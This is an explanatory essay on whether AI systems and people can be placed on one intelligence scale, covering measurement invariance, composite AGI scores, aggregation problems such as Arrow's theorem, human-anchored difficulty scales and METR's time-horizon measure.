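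A developer could train a model on one skill and measure which untrained skills improve, which would be more informative than another analysis of existing scores. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers did not train them for, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

### Two general factors but no joint scale

Even if everyone agreed that there was a general factor in people and another in AI models, this would not put the two groups on one scale.

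| Test-taker | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 4 |
| Person B | 3 | 5 |
| Person C | 4 | 6 |
| Model A | 6 | 1 |
| Model B | 7 | 2 |
| Model C | 8 | 3 |

The correlation between the tests is +1 among the people and +1 among the models, so within each group both tests rank the members in the same order. But if we pool all six, the correlation is about −0.63, because every model scores higher than every person on the first test and lower on the second.

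Principal component analysis of the pooled scores would still yield a strong first component, accounting for about 82% of the variation, but the two tests would have opposite signs. A high score on it would mean doing well on the first test and badly on the second, so the component would mainly distinguish machines from humans.

Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions outside their field, while for several years language models did well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles. A general factor describes how members of a group differ from each other, so to compare people with models, we also need to know whether the tests work the same way in both groups.

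### Measurement invariance

Formally, a test has measurement invariance if, once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing which group they belong to tells us nothing more about the scores they are likely to get. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the condition with a simple model of each question:

score = starting level + loading × ability + noise

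The loading is how much the score rises with ability, and the starting level reflects how easy the question is for that group. Strong invariance requires both to be the same for people and machines. In the example with six test-takers, the scores on the two tests rise together at the same rate in each group, but the starting levels differ. Each person scores two points higher on the second test than on the first, while each model scores five points lower. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the first test is too easy for models, the second is too hard for them, or the tests measure different abilities.

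Researchers can check a single exam question by comparing how well it is answered by groups of test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the exam. This can reveal, for example, a mathematics question whose difficult wording holds back students still learning the language. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each exam 20 times.

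On the chemistry test, students averaged about 71% and chatbots about 76%. But on one question students scored 48% and chatbots 98%, while on another students scored 66% and chatbots 24%. One statistical method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam questions as working differently for the two groups. A second method flagged ten in each exam. Some of these flags may be false alarms, which the researchers checked for by repeating the analysis with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. The 120 chatbot attempts also came from only six systems, so they are much less varied than attempts by 120 students would be. Even so, such large gaps on the chemistry test make it hard to believe that similar averages meant similar knowledge of chemistry.

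Other studies test whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models and found none reliable enough to replace students in trials of new questions. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), questions can fall in much the same order of difficulty for models as for people, but the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for people. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) proposes using such differences to catch students who cheat with chatbots, by looking for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers.

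The failure is even clearer for personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three language models answered a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not show the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that we should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might display a number although the arm has no pulse. That seems right when a tester wants to infer a trait from the score, but it is too strict if the tester only cares about the answers. If a model gets more chemistry questions right than a student, it is better at answering those questions, whether or not the test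 is invariant. Invariance is needed to conclude that the model knows more chemistry in general, or is more intelligent.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to avoid these problems by measuring generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that a real property called intelligence explains the performance (realism). They think only generality is needed, because if overlap between tasks can explain why scores correlate, a hidden ability adds nothing to the explanation.

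One argument against a general factor is that the models with the best scores on ARC puzzles are not always the ones that users prefer on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. This is a good reason not to rely on ARC alone when choosing a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence against a general factor, because scores on most of Epoch AI's benchmarks predict one another well.

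Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports, one trains it for only the first two, and one looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence". The third engineer fails because the sports make incompatible demands, but Dhar and colleagues assume this failure in setting up the story. Among people, fitness and coordination help with all three sports. Whether the tasks we give AI models are more like the sports in the story or more like human sport is an empirical question.

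Their first definition of generality is a system's average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same form but weights tasks by simplicity. The definition is easy to understand and doesn't assume a hidden ability. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging also makes the estimate more reliable, since 100 independent tasks have about a tenth of the sampling error of one. But that holds only if the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, and benchmarks rarely are. When people do better on some tasks and models on others, the result also depends on how often each task is assumed to come up, so someone still has to choose the weights.

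Later, Dhar and colleagues object that an average hides whether a system fails on easy tasks or hard ones. They add a second measure, which is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes over the range of difficulty, so a narrower spread counts as more general.

Dhar and colleagues' formula can rate a weaker system as more general than a stronger one. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The second can do everything the first can and more, but the formula gives the first a generality of about 3.46, eight times the second's score of about 0.43. Dhar and colleagues took this approach from a 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who measured capability separately. Adding capability as a second number makes the result less strange, but generality then no longer replaces a measure of how able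 a system is.

The second measure also requires a single ranking of tasks by difficulty for all the systems it compares. Different chemistry questions were hard for people and for chatbots, so a curve based on human difficulty could make a chatbot's successes look scattered even if they follow a regular pattern of their own.

The simple average is more useful. A hospital could give a random sample of its own paperwork to clerks and to a model, then compare their average results without deciding whether either has general intelligence. If it sampled well, the result would be a good guide to who would do better with the rest of that paperwork, but not to how either would do with a different hospital's.

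## Turning many abilities into one score

Nobody has a random sample of everything people use intelligence for, although a hospital can take one of its own paperwork. To say that machines have caught up with people overall, someone has to list the abilities that count, decide how much weight to give each, and combine the scores. The result is a composite score, a single number calculated from an ability profile using a stated rule.

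### The case against a single number

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected all such numbers in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium. He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. In his view, people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with mice at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end. If that were right, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, but he saw no evidence for any such ranking. He noted that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet is dim by our standards in other ways.

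Kelly expected machines to beat us in many dimensions but never in all of them, because an engineer who improves one thing has to give up something else. This is the weakest part of his essay, because trade-offs limit what designers can do with given resources, but resources grow. A modern phone is better than a desktop computer from 1995 at nearly everything they both do. A system can also pass a task to a specialised part. One reader of *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* pointed out that ChatGPT could not reliably work out what a JavaScript program would do, but could run the program if given the software.

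Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting and arguably unprincipled standard. People stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it, and the paper quotes a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so the choice to measure machines against humans rather than apes needs a reason. People learn languages easily but are bad at abstract logic, and a standard that copies the human profile rewards whatever our species happens to be good at.

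Neither charge seriously weakens the claim that machines are catching up. Writing the standard down and keeping to it stops it from shifting, and people changed their minds about chess partly because they discovered that a machine could play well without general intelligence, which many had thought it would need. Choosing humans over apes as the standard does need defending in a definition of general intelligence, but not when the question is whether machines have caught up with people, because that question already takes people as the standard.

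Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge that the standard is vague is harder to answer. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, tests a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. This Model X might give the system a score of 3.56, but "there will always be a Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They call AI a "strange intelligence", with a mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike any person's, and think we should stop trying to say which kind of entity is smarter and by how much.

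### Playing center field

The computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He left open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argued that "smarter than humans" would still have meaning if it does. He used the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of these skills, and is therefore a better center fielder overall.

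This is an example of dominance. A commenter replied, correctly, that we know what skills a center fielder needs much better than we know the components of intelligence. Felten also picked an easy pair, because two major-league players will usually each be better than the other at some skill. Baseball statisticians still rank such players by estimating how many runs each skill is worth to a team. They can do this because everyone agrees that the team is trying to win, but people use intelligence for many different things.

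Felten expected machines to pass humans in one dimension after another. A reader of *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* asked how long it would be before AI was vastly better than experts at the things it does best and "merely far above them" at the things it now does badly. AI's abilities would then be as uneven as ever, but it would be ahead of experts in all of them.

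### An invented example

Suppose a person scores 50 out of 100 on tests of reasoning, knowledge and learning from experience. An AI system takes the same tests once a year for four years.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Learning | Plain average | The person leads if learning carries more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| System, year 1 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 43.3 | 20% of the weight |
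| System, year 2 | 70 | 95 | 15 | 60 | 48% |
| System, year 3 | 90 | 99 | 45 | 78 | 90% |
| System, year 4 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 84.7 | (never) |

The last column is calculated with reasoning and knowledge sharing the rest of the weight equally. In year 2, the system leads by ten points on the plain average. But someone could reasonably think that learning from experience is about half of intelligence, and that weighting puts the person ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about year 2, because two reasonable models give opposite results.

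The average depends on each test's scale as well as on the weights. Suppose the knowledge test reports its results on a different scale, on which 50 is still 50 but 80 becomes 53, 95 becomes 55 and 99 becomes 56. This could happen if the old scores counted correct answers and the new ones gave less credit for obscure facts. The order of the scores stays the same, but the system's average in year 2 falls from 60 to 46.7, and the person is now ahead with equal weights. Averaging requires more than the order of the scores. A point of knowledge must also be worth a fixed amount of learning, and a weight is an exchange rate of this kind.

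### Combining only the rankings

We could avoid exchange rates by looking only at who scores higher on each test, then counting how many abilities each one leads on. In year 2, the system wins by two abilities to one. But this method counts a narrow lead the same as a huge one, and the result depends on how we divide up the abilities. If the tester splits learning into learning facts, learning skills and learning from mistakes, and the person leads on all of these, the person wins by three to two.

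With more than two test-takers, a vote may not produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in elections in 1785.

| Ability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Person | System A | System B |
| Knowledge | System A | System B | Person |
| Learning | System B | Person | System A |

The person beats system A on two of the three abilities, system A beats system B on two, and system B beats the person on two. Whichever one we call the most intelligent, another beats it on most of the abilities.

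Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings, but adding a new system can change the order of those already ranked. Suppose the person beats system A on three abilities and loses on two. The person's average rank is 1.4 and A's is 1.6, so the person leads. Then a developer releases system B, which is worse than A at everything but better than the person on the two abilities where A already led. The person's average rank worsens to 1.8 while A's stays at 1.6, so A now leads, although neither A nor the person has changed.

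Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever rule can escape all such difficulties. With three or more candidates, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- It always gives a complete and consistent overall ranking.
- A candidate that ranks above another on every ability also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on how the abilities rank those two.
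- No single ability decides every result.

Arrow's theorem is about methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, so a method may still work for the rankings that actually occur. If the abilities mostly rank the candidates in the same order, as they do when there is a strong general factor, cycles like Condorcet's will be rare. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use scores rather than ranks, provided we can say how much of one ability is worth a given amount of another.

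### When every weighting agrees

In year 4 of the example, the system scores above 50 on every test. It therefore comes out ahead under any positive weights, because a weighted average of numbers above 50 is also above 50. Rescaling a test doesn't change this if it preserves the order of the scores, and the system would also win any vote.

This limits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection. A Model Y could still give a very different number in year 4, since the system's lead ranges from 10 to 49 points depending on the weights. But because the system dominates, Model Y could not put the person ahead unless it counted some other ability.

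Whether the system dominates depends on which abilities are on the list. If the tester adds fixing a kitchen tap, at which the person scores 50 and the system 0, the system no longer dominates. The longer and more detailed the list, the harder it is for anyone to lead on all of it, and Leike and Hutter proved that dominance is impossible if the list includes every computable environment. Even people don't lead chimpanzees on every ability. A reader of *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* suggested that a chimp would probably be better than an athletic man at planning a route through the treetops. Another reader had read that bees can count to four or five, which is better than some small children.

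But few people would conclude that chimps and humans can't be ranked for intelligence, because the chimp comes out ahead only if we give most of the weight to moving through treetops and a few similar skills. Year 3 of the example is similar. The system still learns worse than the person, but the person leads only if learning gets about 90% of the weight, which hardly anyone would defend.

The linear model can therefore work well when two minds are far apart in ability, because every defensible weighting ranks them in the same order. It fails when they are nearly equal, because small disagreements about the weights then reverse the result. The more uneven a machine's abilities are, the longer its ranking against humans depends on the weights. A system whose scores all rose together from 49 to 51 would pass through this period almost at once, but the one in the example takes about three years.

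### A score for artificial general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to combine many abilities into one score for comparing AI with people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and those into narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains and made each worth up to 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

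| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage covers requests such as summarising the end of a novel the user showed the model the day before. Retrieval includes recalling facts without making them up, and both models scored zero on that.

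A system can earn at most 10 points in a domain, however good it is. GPT-5 reads and writes much faster than people do, and Khoja and Hiscott (2025) write in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that language models know far more than any human, but GPT-5 gets no extra credit for its speed or knowledge. The total therefore shows how much of a well-educated adult's profile the system covers, not which of the two is ahead overall. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems are narrower than such a person but far smarter at some tasks.

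GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so it would score higher with any positive weights. Because of the cap, a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, so it would score 100% with any other weights too. But GPT-5's score of 57% depends on the weights, and would be about 32% if long-term memory storage carried half the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally.

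Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in all the domains, not just someone with a college degree, so most graduates would presumably score lower. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice in a rival measure that draws on the same CHC theory. It gives half the weight to a sensory and motor domain and the other half to the average of the cognitive domains. A system that got full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' whole list but couldn't move or handle anything might get only half marks here. The measure also grades each domain as 0, 0.5 or 1 on what it calls an ordinal scale, then averages the grades, which assumes that the step from 0 to 0.5 is as big as the step from 0.5 to 1.

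Other researchers have reused the ten scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the domains to two dimensions and omits visual and auditory processing.

The scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thought the later GPT-5.4 would score higher with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

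### Penalising weak areas

In a plain average, a strength can make up for any weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points towards AGI for its speed, although it might be unable to retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

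Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with a family of averages that can penalise weak areas. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. In year 2 of the invented example, the system gets 60 on the plain average, 46.4 on the geometric mean, 32.8 on the harmonic mean and 15 if only its lowest score counts. The person gets 50 on all four, so the system leads only on the plain average. In year 4 the system leads on all four.

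Fourati's overall score is the average of M(p) for p between −1 and 1. He used an earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Overall score | 7% | 24% |

The low figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%, and with a floor of one trillionth it would be about 4%. We can't tell from the test results which floor is right, because a zero here means that the model failed the tasks, and nobody measured how badly.

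The geometric mean also rises sharply when the weakest ability improves. Fourati considers a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its plain average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would go from 16% to about 55%.

In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the new measure's 24% than to the plain average of 58%. He also compares GPT-4's 7% with its score of about 6% on a different benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions. With an easier set of puzzles, the scores would have been closer to the plain average.

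A better argument is that some abilities are useless without others. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. This is true of a three-week project, which a worker who forgets everything overnight will not finish, but it isn't true of everything. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. Multiplying his abilities together would give an intelligence score near zero, which might be a reasonable estimate of his chances of managing a long project but would not describe his mind well.

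Whether a score should penalise weak abilities depends on how the work uses them. Someone who needs a translation on Monday and arithmetic on Tuesday loses little by averaging, because a bad result on one day does not affect the other. Fourati agrees that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

### What price indices can teach

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they measure inflation. Thousands of prices rise and fall by different amounts, and there is no natural weighting of bread against train fares. If food gets 10% more expensive and fares get 5% cheaper, prices rise by 7% for a household that spends four fifths of its budget on food and one fifth on fares. They fall by 2% for a household that spends one fifth on food and four fifths on fares. Few people conclude that inflation is a meaningless concept because the rate depends on how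 prices are weighted.

The weights in a price index are chosen, but not arbitrarily. They come from surveys of what households buy, because the index is meant to track the cost of living. The statistics office publishes the weights, so a pensioners' group can calculate its own index if pensioners buy different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel move too quickly from saying that someone must choose the weights to concluding that the choice is arbitrary. The hospital's paperwork determines the weights for its score in much the same way as household shopping determines the weights for a price index. The resulting score doesn't measure intelligence in general, just as a price index doesn't measure the price of things in general.

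Publishing the weights also lets someone who thinks Hendrycks and colleagues undervalue memory change its weight and recalculate the score. Readers can't do this with a claim that doesn't define AGI. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

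Scoring people and machines on one scale is like comparing price levels between two countries, because the result depends on what is included. People tend to buy more of whatever is cheap where they live, so Japan tends to look expensive if you price a typical Italian shopping basket, and Italy does if you price a Japanese one. Price indices work best for comparing one country with itself a year earlier, when people still buy much the same things, but people and machines differ more than that. A list of tasks that people do every day favours people, who have practised them all their lives, while a list drawn from what customers already ask chatbots to do favours chatbots. Economists usually price both baskets and average the results, but when the two baskets give different answers about which country is more expensive, they report that too.

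## Scales anchored to human performance

We can't tell from a weighted score of 57% how a machine compares with people unless we know how people score. A score can describe performance on the task itself or performance relative to other people. A high-jump coach, for example, can say that an athlete cleared 1.80 metres or that she jumped higher than 95% of the women at her club. Psychologists call the first kind of score criterion-referenced and the second norm-referenced.

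A high jumper's ability can be reported as the height she clears, such as 1.80 metres, or as the percentage of her club she can outjump. Someone who knows nothing about the high jump can't tell whether 1.80 metres is good. The percentage doesn't tell us what she can jump over, and it falls if better jumpers join the club. A researcher can likewise report that an AI model can do programming tasks that take a person two hours, or that it beats 80% of adults at reasoning.

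### Which people set the human level

The "human level" on a test depends on whose performance sets it. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts average about 70% on questions in their own field, while most other people do little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scored 50% would be far above the average adult and well below the average expert.

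Researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online volunteers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Romero and colleagues would rather use everyone alive. They acknowledge that this includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine could reach this human level more easily than it could match healthy, educated adults. The best population depends on the question. To find out whether a model can replace radiologists, researchers should compare it with radiologists, since the average person can't read a scan.

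The DeepMind framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. Testers would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and then calculate the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of each system across the ten faculties, with no overall score. The paper illustrates these profiles only with imaginary systems, because good tests are still scarce for several faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking).

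Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for people's mental tests. Only about one person in 11 would then be above the median on all ten faculties, and another one in 11 would be below it on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would score lower than the first group and higher than the second on all ten. Compared with any of the remaining nine in 11, it would be better at some faculties and worse at others.

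### Rating what a task demands

Norms require people to take the test, and most AI benchmarks have been taken by few people. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a criterion-referenced method that needs no new human results. For each of 18 kinds of demand, a written guide describes questions at each level, from 0 (almost no demand) to 5 and above. The demands include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. Another, volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer the question.

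A language model reads each question and rates it on all 18 dimensions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version covered 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. As in the C-test of 2026, a model's ability on one dimension is the level at which it would succeed half the time. To find that level, researchers leave out questions that are more demanding on some other dimension. Otherwise a model that knew the physics but got the arithmetic wrong would seem to lack knowledge of physics.

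The levels let researchers compare questions from different benchmarks, but level 3 for attention is not necessarily as hard for people as level 3 for knowledge. Romero and colleagues tried to correct this by working out what share of humanity could answer questions at each level.

### From test-takers to everyone alive

They started with questions that already had published human success rates and kept only those answerable without a picture.

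| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | mainly two very large international samples with average ages of about 25 | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly middle-aged or older | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 adults in the US and UK | 401 |

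A language model then rated the questions with the ADeLe guides. None of the groups represents the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to convert each group's success rate into a worldwide one. For one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates the length of his steps to how many he takes per minute. Only 19% got it right. The researchers gave the models the question and this figure, described the pupils, and asked the models what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly in 2025, considering age, schooling, forgetting and health, among other things. They used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

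The next step turns the estimated share of people who succeed, p, into a level:

L = −log_B(p)

Here B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If B is 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2. If 5% of the world could work out the man's walking speed, that question would be at level 1.3.

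ADeLe originally assumed a base of 10 for every dimension. To check this, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which each dimension had the highest rating, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rated level, and fitted a straight line through the averages. The slope of the line gives the base for that dimension. The resulting bases were very different.

| Dimension | Fitted base | Who succeeds at level 2, from the base alone | Who succeeds at level 2, from the fitted line |
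|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 90 |
| Attention | 17 | about 1 in 300 | about 1 in 135 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 26 | about 1 in 50 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 2 in 5 | about 1 in 8 |

The third column is calculated from the formula, which gives p = 1/B² at level 2. It suggests that about 40 times as many people can answer a level-2 question correctly if its main demand is knowledge rather than volume. But this assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0, and the fitted lines don't start at 100% success. The last column uses each line's starting point as well as its slope, which reduces the gap between volume and knowledge to less than a factor of two. The slope matters more at higher levels. At level 4, the lines give success rates of about 1 in 90,000 for volume and 1 in 1,400 for knowledge.

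The paper also uses two formulas for the level, −log_B(p) and log_B(√B/p). The second comes from the original ADeLe work and always gives a result half a level higher. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2 by the first formula and 2.5 by the second. The choice of formula doesn't affect the bases, because adding half a level everywhere doesn't change a slope. But the share of people who can manage "level 2" is about three times as large by the second formula as by the first, or nearly six times as large for volume.

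The exact bases are uncertain because each line is fitted to at most five averages. The line for social reasoning slopes the wrong way, with higher-rated questions coming out easier, probably because there were too few questions at levels 3 and 4. But the more general finding, that a level of comprehension and a level of volume represent very different amounts of human difficulty, is probably right. A model that rises from level 2 to level 4 in volume overtakes nearly everyone who was still ahead of it, while the same rise in comprehension overtakes only some of the people ahead.

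### How good the estimates are

The researchers tested the language models by giving them the success rate of one subgroup of test-takers, such as women or younger people, and asking for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the models' answers were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points.

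A simpler method is to assume that the full sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. This gives an average error of 6.8 points on ICAR, so the models helped there. On TIMSS the error is 12.9 points, which two of the five models beat by less than one point and the other three did not beat. The simple method was also better than the models at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty. The language models were therefore hardly better than the simple method when people differed a lot between countries, as they do in the world population.

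The TIMSS errors also varied by country. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. For another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, no better than guessing. Romero and colleagues see this difference as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a serious problem for a world scale, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

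Nobody can check the final step, from the sample to the whole world, in the same way, because nobody knows the true worldwide rates. But we can compare the language models' estimates with each other. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the sample's actual results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Some difference is expected, because the world's population differs from the sample. But these averages imply that the two models' estimates differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average, so at least one model's estimates must be far from the true rates.

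Small errors also matter more at high levels. Estimating a true rate of 50% as 53% hardly changes the level, but estimating a true rate of 1% as 4% moves a question from level 2 to level 1.4. The scale is therefore least precise for questions that few people can answer, which are the most important ones for judging strong AI systems.

### Measuring feet in feet

Romero and colleagues defend building a scale from human performance and then using it to measure people, which might seem circular. They reply that we could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure both people's feet and other objects. This is a good answer because, once people have agreed on the unit, a particular foot can turn out to be longer or shorter than one foot, and so can a table.

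The difficulty of a question depends on who is answering it. Some of the chemistry questions, for example, were hard for people and easy for a chatbot. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that people and language models tend to fail on the same questions when difficulty is measured well. This supports using one scale for both, though there may still be many exceptions. Another problem is that researchers use the scale to measure language models after relying on language models to rate the questions and estimate how people worldwide would do on them. Testing a few hundred people in several of the countries where the models did badly would be a much better check than asking another model.

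### METR's time horizon

The best-known human-anchored scale for AI is based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, where the researchers worked, has continued the measurements.

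METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates its success to the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

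chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length for people, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. For an imaginary model with h = 4 hours and k = 1, the chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. METR publishes both horizons, and the choice makes a large difference to how capable a model sounds.

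Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the first five values below.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

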